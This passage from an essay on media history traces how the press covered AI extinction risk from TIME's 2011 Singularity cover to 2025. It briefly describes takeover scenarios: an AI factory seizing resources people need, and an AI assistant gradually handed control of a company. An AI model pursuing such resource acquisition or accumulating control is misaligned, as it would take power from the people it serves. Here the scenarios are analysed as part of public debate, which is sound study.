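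Entman objected to simple counting because a short warning can still be prominent. Grossman's warning was not prominent, since it is missing from the cover line, the contents page and the closing paragraphs, and he gave no reasons for it that a reader could assess. He came closest to giving one when he wrote that a new AI "might not feel like competing with us for resources". The Institute's argument was about resources, but it did not depend on what the machine felt like doing. Grossman also quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, and he too ended the quotation just before the proviso about keeping the machine under control.

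Other journalists at the same Summit heard more about danger, so the event alone does not explain his omission. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* set the conquest of death beside the chance that it could all go badly wrong, "resulting in what some have dubbed the 'nerdocalypse'". Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* led with a remark by Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, that either robots will kill you and everyone you love or you will live forever, while TIME's cover mentioned only immortality.

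Those two headlines are sillier than TIME's, but the danger is more visible in them. Grossman wrote more respectfully but said less about the risk, so ranking the three pieces by respectfulness alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone interested in AI danger.

### How other writers took it

Ronald Bailey, who had covered the Institute for the magazine Reason since at least 2009, called TIME's article "pretty respectful" in his Reason piece *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*. He reasoned that a topic on the cover of "stodgy old Time" must be mainstream, unless it had already passed its peak. The Foresight Institute, a think tank that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, welcomed the "prominent and generally favorable coverage".

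The most excited response was Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?*, whose writer noted that every edition of TIME worldwide had the same cover and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far. The writer compared it with the December 2009 cover of the men's magazine GQ, which advertised a Singularity story under a picture of the singer Rihanna with the words "It's Almost Here – Now Things Get Really Freaky." The writer concluded that in just over a year the subject had gone from freakish to deserving a long explanation in a highly regarded journal. This is an early version of the claim that 2011 was a turning point, and it is based on two magazine covers.

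None of these three writers mentioned danger in their comments. One other review did, The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011), published the day Grossman's story went online. Its writer had followed the subject for years, found nothing new in the article, and complained that "Grossman doesn't explore the pessimist view". The writer guessed that Grossman had left it out because it was frightening and he wanted to inspire people. The writer then explained Vassar's pessimism as a fear that an unfriendly machine "will want to enslave humans (think The Matrix)" and use their brains for computation.

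Editors at the news digest The Week changed the framing of Grossman's article more than any of the critics did. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* lists "5 incredible predictions" from the article and adds little to them. They are human-level computers by the end of the 2020s, the Singularity in 2045, functional immortality, the return of the dead and the conquest of the universe. The list leaves out Grossman's plea for careful evaluation, as well as Bray and the other doubters. The summary under the headline describes TIME as saying "ominously" that our species may become obsolete by 2045, although Grossman's tone was closer to amused wonder.

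The Week added a robot-apocalypse frame that Grossman's article had largely avoided. Its second prediction ends with an altered version of his one sentence about annihilation: "The robots will turn on us, in a Terminator-style twist." Grossman had written about computers and never mentioned the Terminator. He named HAL and two friendly film robots to explain what AI could not yet do.

### The front page in 2009

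The New York Times had run a front-page story about losing control of AI a year and a half before TIME's cover. It was reporting on a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, whose president was then Horvitz. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. After months of email and telephone calls, most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms.

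The New York Times headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" (2009) made the meeting sound like a warning. The article's first full paragraph of explanation described "impressed and alarmed" computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. The caption under a photograph of a robot plugging itself into a wall read "Servant now, master later?"

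Further down, however, the reporter wrote that the researchers agreed HAL was a long way off and generally discounted the idea of highly centralised superintelligences. Horvitz compared the talk of superintelligent machines to the Rapture. The researchers worried about criminals using fake voices, software that mines personal data from phones, robots that kill without a human decision, and lost jobs. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about how much data companies and others collect on people's lives.

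The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report the next month, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had examined these fears recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do. Some panelists wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge its likelihood.

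Not everyone was sceptical. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the front-page story read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". But David McAllester, who was at the meeting, told him that a self-improving "AI chain reaction" could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually, though Fortnow believed it never would.

The panel wanted to calm people down, but the front-page headline was about worried scientists. The reporter's facts were mostly consistent with the panel's own report, and a patient reader would have found them. The headline, caption and opening influenced the story's framing more than those facts did, much as Kaste framed his radio segment by setting its beginning and end in the Institute's apartment.

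### Thirty years of the New York Times

Horvitz later helped to measure the coverage he had been part of. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined every article the New York Times had published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million in total. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept the more than 8,000 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

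Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a film about an android that outwits its makers. The workers agreed almost completely on relevance, but only 70% agreed on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic.

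Fast and Horvitz then dropped the irrelevant paragraphs, grouped the rest by article, and calculated what share of each year's articles mentioned AI. The share fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the technology collapsed in a so-called AI winter, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds increased after 2009.

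AI coverage therefore stayed fairly optimistic overall, but some fears became more common. The share of AI articles that raised loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. Concerns about jobs and about machines without ethics also rose, as did hopes for healthcare and education. From 2010 to 2015, "doomsday" was among the newspaper's index terms most strongly linked to AI, but so were "driverless vehicles" and "cloud computing", and a term needed to be attached to only two AI articles to qualify.

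The share tripled but remained small. Workers found loss of control in 231 paragraphs across the whole period, about eight a year in a newspaper that published around 100,000 articles annually. Fast and Horvitz paid 15 cents for each worker's task and $3,825 altogether, which implies about 8,500 paragraphs in total, of which 231 is 2.7%.

Even this figure may be too high, because a single worker's vote was enough to attach a label. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule by hand for one concern, military uses of AI. Of the paragraphs that at least one worker had flagged, 81% expressed the concern. Requiring two votes out of three removed every false alarm but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They accepted some false alarms because many of the concerns were rare. If the same rates held for loss of control, and if the 231 paragraphs include those with one vote, then about 187 were genuine and a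 two-vote rule would have found about 110, a little over 1% of the total. But nobody checked the loss-of-control labels in the newspaper this way, and a reference to Skynet may be easier to recognise than a military application.

The growth is less sensitive to careless labelling than the level, since workers probably made similar mistakes with old and new paragraphs. But its starting point is weak, because the study's data for the 1980s cover only 1986 to 1989, and the whole collection has so few paragraphs about loss of control that a handful of articles could noticeably change the comparison.

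The study also can't separate the robot-apocalypse frame from the serious-risk frame, because a joke about Skynet and a careful account of the Institute's argument both count as loss of control. Fast and Horvitz's own example of the concern is the opening sentence about alarmed scientists from the 2009 Asilomar story, although those scientists were mostly sceptical about it. Workers also had to flag only one paragraph for the whole article to count. If Grossman's piece had appeared in the Times, his sentence about annihilation could have been enough to classify a 4,000-word article on immortality as loss of control.

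Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion and wrote that the trends suggest a growing public belief that dangerous AI may soon be possible, but their counts only measure what journalists printed. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on comments about AI posted to Reddit from 2010 to 2015. In a sample of 100 posts, the program was right about 80% of the time when it detected loss of control. The share of comments mentioning the subject followed a similar trend to the newspaper's. This makes the trend less likely to be specific to one newspaper, but Reddit users and Times reporters could both have been reacting to the same films, products and famous people.

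### Jokes in April, timing in October

Two months after TIME's cover, journalists had another occasion to write about machines destroying humanity. In the *Terminator* television series, Skynet comes online on 19 April 2011 and attacks two days later. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its story *Calling John Connor! Skynet will destroy humanity tomorrow, sorta*, a reference to the hero of the films. Its writer counted seven official *Terminator* timelines and quoted James Cameron, who directed the first film, saying the real threat was global warming. The Daily Edge (2011), an Irish site, named MTV, the Guardian and the music magazine NME among those spreading word of "Judgement Day".

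For BBC News, Smith (2011) used the date to introduce an article about real technology, *How close were the Terminator films to the reality of 2011?* The fictional date gave editors a reason to run a story that week, which the Institute's argument could not. These stories are little evidence of how often reporters joked before or after February, but they do show that some still used the joke after TIME's cover.

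In October of that year, the argument was more serious and concerned when the Singularity would arrive. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's Technology Review shortly before the Singularity Summit. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that faster hardware is not enough for human-level AI, because somebody also has to write the software. That would require researchers to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045.

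His main reason was what he and Greaves called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about the brain, the more complexity they find, so knowledge of it doesn't accelerate the way chip speeds do. Copying a brain would not avoid this problem, since researchers would still have to know how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight a programmer could not simulate from its complete anatomy alone.

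AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, judged that Allen had not given enough support for his claims about the pace of progress, and that other experts disagreed. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil wrote that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's book but "has not actually read the book", and had cited only an essay from 2001. Andrew Sullivan's blog, the Dish, presented the two positions side by side in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

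The exchange was about timing and had little bearing on AI risk. Allen and Greaves allowed that this kind of singularity "might one day occur", according to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of summaries. If they were right that it was far off, people had longer to prepare, but the machine would be no safer when it came. In their Big Think piece, Ayesha and Parag Khanna accurately described the debate as "not what happens after the Singularity, but when will it happen".

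The 2011 Summit gave reporters little reason to turn to AI risk. Of the 24 items on the programme, only Yudkowsky's had friendly AI in its title, though speakers may have discussed the dangers of AI in other talks. Ken Jennings, who had recently lost to Watson, spoke about the human brain in *Jeopardy!*. Shermer wrote in his Scientific American column that he had to speak early because a computer scientist's swarm of small robots would not work, apparently because of interference from someone's wireless equipment.

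One speaker, the filmmaker Jason Silva, told *The future cometh* that a Singularity Summit "provides an anchor that gives legitimacy to these ideas", by which he meant mainly immortality and the merging of humans and machines. But he said the organisers needed to work on their "aesthetic framing". A year later, Mic's *Human Immortality* still presented the 2012 Summit as a gathering that looked forward to the day when people live forever. A speaker's claim that solving friendly AI is "the key to saving the world" came at the end of a string of quotations.

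### Was 2011 a turning point?

The rise in coverage in the Times began in 2009, before TIME's cover appeared, so the cover cannot have caused it. But few other magazines could introduce the Singularity to so many people, and some later reporter or editor may well have taken the subject more seriously as a result. MIRI's page for the Summit cites the TIME article as a credential, which suggests that the organisers thought it would impress people.

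The cover story could still have sped up the rise, and Fast and Horvitz's figures cannot rule that out. They counted by year, so a jump in 2011 would not show whether coverage increased after Grossman's article or after Watson's victory in the same month. Grossman told readers to watch for Watson. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise unclear, but note that it followed the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar. That story was about Horvitz's own meeting, so he was hardly a neutral judge of its importance, though the paper does not claim that it caused the rise.

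The cover may have changed the tone of coverage but not the amount. Bailey and the Big Think writer both noticed the respectful tone, which contrasts with the GQ headline. But the Times had already published a long, friendly business story on Kurzweil in 2010, the one that so annoyed Horgan. In *Machine Intelligence*, Myers (2009) had reported for Forbes on more than 800 people paying up to $498 for a weekend at the Summit to hear "well-known tech soothsayers", a phrase that is teasing but not contemptuous. The Skynet stories in April also suggest that any new seriousness did not spread far. A proper test would compare the tone of many articles from before and after February 2011, with jokes and serious reports coded separately, and Fast and Horvitz's labels don't do that.

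The evidence best fits the view that the cover reflected existing interest in the Singularity rather than created it. By the time TIME's editors chose it, Kurzweil had published a bestseller, two documentaries about him were in circulation, Google and NASA had lent their names to his university, and GQ and the New York Times had run their stories. Editors of general news magazines often take up a subject after others have shown that readers will want it. If so, Grossman's article is good evidence that the Singularity had become a respectable topic by early 2011, but it doesn't do much to explain why.

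Grossman's Singularity cover story for TIME was mostly about immortality. It persuaded at least some readers to take the idea of living forever seriously, but gave them almost no information for judging whether AI might kill them. TIME ran its cover on AI and the end of humanity in 2023.

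## When did extinction risk from AI become ordinary news?

Extinction risk from AI became ordinary news in the spring of 2023. By then political and business reporters could cover it like any other warning, quoting both proponents and doubters, without first explaining that it wasn't science fiction. The change came without any AI disaster, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and just as the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk. But when eminent people gave the same warning in 2012, editors illustrated the story with pictures of the Terminator.

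### Cambridge and the "robot uprising"

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist and former Royal Society president Martin Rees, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They wanted to study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change as well as AI. The announcement included the lighthearted remark that Cambridge had recently turned 800 and that the founders hoped to improve its chances of reaching 1,000.

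Most of the headlines were about robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the Terminator at the top, spent three sentences on film plots before getting to the researchers' reasons, and ended with "Survival of the human race permitting, the centre will launch next year." It did give the reasons, however. Price had told the AFP news agency that the danger might come from computers that aren't hostile to people, "machines whose interests don't include us". This summarizes the Singularity Institute's argument and describes more or less the opposite of an uprising.

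Other writers worked from the BBC's version. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012), which credits the BBC, says the centre plans "(believe it or not)" to study robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". Hill, in *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column for a local paper in British Columbia, accepted three of the four dangers on the BBC's list and wondered whether the other was "mildly paranoid" or worse. The BBC had listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change but not AI, so the danger Hill mocked was presumably artificial life.

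HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* said the centre would look into "robot armageddon" alongside other "possible, though fringe" causes of human downfall, which presumably included climate change. Within the week, net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) listed the threats the founders had named, observed that everyone seemed to be focusing on the robots, and expressed sympathy for them.

Some reporters covered the same announcement seriously, which shows that it did not have to be written up as a story about an uprising. In the Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), Price compared the danger to what people have done to other animals by spreading across the planet and using up the resources the animals depended on. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed robots that escape our control with nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change,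 and quoted Rees on threats that come from human activity.

An Oxford University blog, Practical Ethics, collected the headlines and tried to explain them. The blogger argued that an old university studying wild future threats makes a striking contrast, and that editors will run a striking story even if it looks silly. Editors illustrate automation gone wrong with the picture everyone already knows, even when the researchers have explained that they mean something else. Other outlets copy the story, and readers, including journalists who later cover the subject, get their idea of it from the copies.

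If that is right, the founders' eminence encouraged the joke. A former president of the Royal Society who could be described as preparing for the Terminator made a better story than a worried charity in a Berkeley apartment. The founders' standing brought the subject more coverage in 2012, but it did not settle how reporters would frame it.

The blogger also said that readers apply a "silliness heuristic" to such stories. They decide from the surface of a message whether it deserves any thought, and whatever they associate with something silly looks silly too. A claim can seem silly because it offends common sense, because believing it would change nothing for the listener, because the wrong sort of people hold it, or because it would cause trouble among the listener's friends. Hearing the claim from a Cambridge professor helps with doubts about who holds it, but does little to make it fit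 common sense.

The blogger accepted that everybody needs some filter of this kind. If experts disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would happily pay astronomers to find out, but nobody would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. The dispute was over whether AI was more like the asteroid or the demons, and the blogger complained that people laughed before checking whether experts disagreed. One remedy was for researchers to call their subject "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", which no journalist would mock but no grant body would care about. The blogger preferred leading people to the conclusion one sensible step at a time, but warned that this might take a lifetime.

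### A taxi in Copenhagen

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) told New York Times readers how the centre began. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price wrote that he would not have been surprised to hear this from the driver, but although he had heard of the intelligence explosion, he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone anyone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". He introduced Tallinn to Rees, and they started the centre.

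Hossenfelder heard Tallinn make the case in the same city that summer and decided not to take it very seriously. She and Price both listened because Tallinn's reputation impressed them, but only Price changed what he was working on.

The remark in the taxi may also explain the oddest headline in the Oxford collection, "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". Tallinn had said the two were equally likely, and he was talking about his own chances. Price added that he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was that day, and that Tallinn himself was not always so pessimistic.

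In his own essay, Price could leave the robots out. He advised readers who were stuck on what intelligence is to think about what it does. People dominate the planet because they are much better than other species at controlling their environment, so the question is whether machines might do that even better. A machine wouldn't need to write philosophy to be dangerous. One that made IKEA furniture could be dangerous if it worked out that it could make far more by taking over resources that people need to live. Price also reported that a Cambridge zoologist he had met found AI risk far-fetched and was more worried about designer bacteria.

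He ended by noting that many people don't wear seat belts in taxis, out of optimism or a feeling that caution isn't cool. He thought worrying about catastrophe "may have similar image problems". He did not mention that press coverage had given his centre an image problem two months earlier.

### Scott Alexander's spoof

In 2014, Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both warned publicly about advanced AI. That August, after the book came out but before Hawking's best-known warning, the blogger Scott Alexander published a set of spoof news items on Slate Star Codex, titled *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*.

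In one of them, scientists warn that runaway global warming could begin when carbon dioxide reaches 500 parts per million, and more conservative colleagues tell the public to relax because "Carbon dioxide levels are not that high yet." In another, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and, if the bombs hit the right factories, put thousands of people out of work. In a third, an asteroid might strike the Earth at any time, so geologists recommend stabilising the nation's cliffs against landslides. In a fourth, tacticians fear that Russia will invade Ukraine, perhaps by parachuting in the 5th Battalion at night. Experts reply that the 5th Battalion can't do night drops, and the reporter concludes that there will be no invasion.

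Only two of the nine items are about films. One opens like a thriller, and another is a rigorous article on climate change illustrated with a picture from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Most of the rest make fun of journalists who no longer joke about the subject but still misunderstand it. These journalists replace an enormous danger with a small familiar one, or treat an objection to one scenario as an answer to all of them. Alexander began by admitting that the press had done "a much better job than I expected" and deserved some credit. This is decent evidence that coverage had improved, because Alexander was worried about AI and was mocking reporters when he wrote it.

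The spoof is still a little unfair to journalists. It works because readers already know that hurricanes and nuclear weapons are real. Readers had no such experience of superintelligent machines, and a reporter who wrote in 2014 that AI was not that capable yet was telling them something useful about how much time they might have. One commenter pointed out that a journalist who looked into AI would find most computer scientists discussing its dangers much like those of any other technology, and only a few people, mostly outside the academic mainstream, talking about extinction. "So that's what they write about," the commenter wrote. "I don't really blame them." Another asked what had happened to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

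In January 2015 a large group of researchers and executives signed an open letter on AI. An NPR commentary that month, which the Boston broadcaster GBH also published, began by noting that the Singularity's pessimists were "in the news lately". The commentator had just heard Bostrom on the radio and was not persuaded, arguing that the Singularity was science fiction because nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba.

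The commentator also had a moral objection. Either machines can't have values, in which case Bostrom was only talking about safe appliances, or they can, in which case they are persons and imposing our values on them is a kind of slavery. This is more interesting than a joke about Skynet, but it doesn't address Price's furniture factory example. A machine could pursue a goal very effectively without being a person, and calling it an appliance would not make it safe. The commentator also said the signatories were urging everyone to slow down. Price's later essay, *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, described the letter as a call for research to make AI safe and beneficial, which is a much milder request.

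Price saw "encouraging signs" in the letter, which had many thousands of signatures, and in a new safety partnership among Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. But he noticed that much of the discussion was still about short-term safety and effects such as lost jobs. Alexander had made the same complaint, using the example of unemployed survivors of a nuclear war.

### Two White House briefings

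At the end of March 2023, TIME published an essay in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Without one, he wrote, "literally everyone on Earth will die." The line came up at a White House press briefing on 30 March. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that Peter Doocy of Fox News first brought up a different document, an open letter asking AI companies to pause. He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks to society and humanity, and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Nobody laughed at the question, and Jean-Pierre gave a dull answer about a policy blueprint from the previous October.

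Doocy then quoted an unnamed expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the death of everyone on Earth, and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who called his delivery "quite something". "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times in the whole exchange, and ended it by thanking him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

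The laughter doesn't necessarily show contempt for the idea, because Doocy had set the line up as a joke and people may have been laughing at the understatement. Moments earlier, the press secretary had answered his question about the pause letter soberly, and between the laughs she said, "We are taking this very seriously." The next reporter's apology is stronger evidence, because it shows that at least one journalist present considered the end of the world the lighter subject, although mentioning a colleague in a Russian jail would have made most audiences serious.

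Other journalists framed the exchange differently. The full headline of Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* also mentioned the slaughter of all life on Earth in a "Robot Apocalypse", and the writer misdated the Thursday briefing to Friday. The headline of Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, led with the laugh, but a line below it said Doocy wanted to know whether the president was as concerned as some AI experts. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* is a straight political story about an administration staying out of a growing debate.

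On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Hassabis had spoken at the 2010 Singularity Summit, though Grossman had not listed him. Horvitz and Selman, whose 2009 panel had mostly doubted that machines would escape human control, also signed.

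The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, about the sentence. The reporter got the name of the centre slightly wrong and understated the number of signatories as "dozen experts", but asked without joking whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby answered that there is promise and peril, and "yes, we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023). The stenographer recorded laughter at a joke about the debt limit later that afternoon, but none during this exchange.

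The transcripts don't really show that official Washington began taking extinction risk seriously between March and May, since Jean-Pierre and Kirby gave nearly the same answer. People in the room laughed in March and not in May, but Doocy had told a joke and the reporter in May had not. Kirby, whose job is national security, had also just spent most of an hour on Ukraine, North Korea and Kosovo. The March briefing alone offers a better comparison, because a letter with a thousand signatures got a straight answer there and one man's prediction got a laugh. Even then, the wording differed as well as who was making the claim, and an official can respond more easily to "profound risks" than to a prediction that everyone will die.

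### Why the sentence worked on reporters

The Center for AI Safety had made its one-sentence warning easy to report. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, according to Columbia Journalism Review's article on the statement, *Q&A* (2023). The signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, so they left both out. Reporters needed something familiar to compare AI with, and the 2023 statement gave them pandemics and nuclear war, whereas in 2012 they had chosen the Terminator.

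The signatories also had a different kind of standing from Price and Rees, who were distinguished but did not build AI. Roose could open the New York Times report with industry leaders warning about "the artificial intelligence technology they were building", which is news even if the reader thinks they are wrong. But working in the industry also gave sceptics a reason to question the signatories' motives, which they had not had with the charity in Berkeley because it had nothing to sell. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, included the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

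ChatGPT must have helped make extinction risk ordinary news. In the subheading of *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), the Associated Press reported that worries about AI outsmarting people had intensified with the rise of chatbots like ChatGPT. The Columbia Journalism Review also attributed the spread of dire warnings partly to new tools that generate convincing text and images. These are journalists' impressions, and we can't use them to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the people giving the warnings, since Altman was an important source largely because of ChatGPT. But the signatures on the warning can't explain how editors who could only picture a dangerous AI in 2012 by thinking of a film had probably talked to a chatbot themselves by 2023, and ChatGPT can.

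### "The End of Humanity"

TIME's issue of 12 June 2023 had the cover line "The End of Humanity", with the "a" and "i" in "Humanity" glowing, and underneath it "How Real is the Risk?" Twelve years earlier, the magazine had promised immortality on its cover and barely mentioned danger inside. Hendrycks (2023) wrote one of the articles in the 2023 issue, *Survival of the Fittest*, in which he asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails. The assistant gets better at the work than the staff, so the executive gives it the whole inbox and then other work. The scenario involves no battle and begins with people voluntarily handing over control, one convenient task at a time.

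Some people mocked the cover. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News* relies on a handful of unnamed Twitter users, one of whom wrote "Tech doomers at it again". Another brought up an old TIME cover about the Y2K computer bug, and others posted pictures of Elmo. TheWrap's writer thought the magazine mainly wanted attention, and noted that an AI catastrophe had so far happened only in films like *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The writer gave only one grudging paragraph to the second half of the cover line, which leaves the matter open.

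The Columbia Journalism Review's article, from 7 June, drew a more useful conclusion for reporters. It argued that even if experts disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, the disagreement itself makes the subject an existential one, and journalists may have to "get used to covering it on such terms". Its writers interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The Bulletin already covered AI in a section called "Disruptive Technologies", next to its sections on nuclear risk, biosecurity and climate change.

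Skynet came up in that interview as well, and Mike Laws, the interviewer, hoped Mecklin would forgive the reference. By June 2023 a journalist felt the need to apologise for mentioning Skynet, though it was still the quickest way to explain the subject. Mecklin then used it himself to explain what superintelligence meant, and the two went on to discuss their favourite doomsday films.

The targets of the jokes had also changed. In 2010 Horgan had mocked people for believing in the Singularity. The linguist Emily Bender, whom the article quotes, mocked company leaders for pretending to believe in it. She compared them to a *Scooby-Doo* villain who dresses up as a monster to distract people from an ordinary crime, in this case data theft, biased systems and pollution.

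By July the main complaint in serious publications was that extinction was getting too much attention. The scientific journal Nature had told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the editors could not have the expertise to dismiss the danger. They compared the situation to the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that the booster seals might fail in the cold.

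Price and Connelly conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody had yet built the AI in question. Still, Price had faced headlines about robot uprisings at the end of 2012, and by 2023 he was arguing with Nature about priorities. The older framing persisted, and he and Connelly also objected to a Washington Post article that quoted critics calling the warnings "closer to a religion than research".

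### Still joking in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title makes the claim that had amused people in the briefing room. A month later, in *Apocalypse Now?* for Fox News, the media columnist Howard Kurtz (2025) called the press's interest in AI doom sudden, though the one-sentence statement had come out more than two years earlier. He did not mention the book. His examples were a New York Times column headlined "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World" and a Washington Post article by Eric Oliver, a professor at the University of Chicago, on whether AI will destroy us.

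New York Times columnist Stephen Witt reported that Bengio lost sleep over the possibility that an AI might engineer a virus to eliminate humanity, and balanced this with a cheerful view from Meta's AI chief. Kurtz guessed that readers would remember Bengio's sleeplessness. He may be right, though he offered no evidence. Entman had earlier given journalists a similar warning.

Kurtz joked throughout his column. He followed Oliver's sentence about the destruction of humanity with "Have a nice day!" Oliver had written that some industry leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but added that the data behind such figures were mysterious. Kurtz dropped that caveat for the sake of a joke and gave the chance as one in four. He told readers to look on the bright side, since they had three chances in four of living out their lives. He later moved on to fake videos of dead celebrities.

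But Kurtz did not mock the people who gave the warnings, and he found it strange that AI's creators "didn't – or couldn't – build in some safety measures". His jokes are closer to the nervous ones people make about a medical test. A content analysis that counted only whether a story contained a joke would group him with Horgan in 2010 and miss most of what had changed since.

By then, some headlines had moved from the future tense to the present. In March 2026 Fortune published "Rogue AI is already here", an article by David Krueger, the AI researcher who originally suggested the one-sentence format for the 2023 statement.

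### Horgan stops laughing

Horgan returned to the subject on 25 October 2025 in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025). He recalled that when he debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, the audience laughed at his story about a drug trip in which he became a godlike cosmic computer and didn't enjoy it. He had thought of the Singularity as a joke then, "a harmless cult for techies", but he wrote that it now scared him because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump.

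ChatGPT had surprised him. He expected the investment bubble to burst, but thought chatbots would survive it as the internet had survived the dot-com crash. Trump mattered because some of the world's richest men, including Altman, Musk, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, had come to believe in some version of the Singularity and then grown close to a president who promoted AI investment and cut regulation. He wrote that smirking at the cult was no longer enough and that somebody had to expose it.

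A product and the believers' change in standing alarmed Horgan too, but they did not persuade him of the warning. In 2010 he had argued that clever and successful people can believe foolish things. He still thought so, and he was frightened by how much power the believers had acquired. In his column he described many harms, including pollution from data centres, lost jobs, surveillance and an arms race between the United States and China, but he did not discuss whether a very capable machine might pursue goals of its own. He stood by his 2008 description of the Singularity as an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy, and the only annihilation he mentioned was one that people would cause themselves, in a war fought with AI.

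## What do systematic counts of AI coverage show?

Researchers who have counted articles found that AI coverage was more positive than negative for decades, then became more worried after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But extinction was still a small part of coverage in late 2024, when the largest counts end. These findings offer some support for both the popular belief that journalists mostly frighten people about AI and the opposing one that they mostly advertise it.

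### The "Terminator Syndrome"

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories and an obsession with killer robots. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, disagreed with them.

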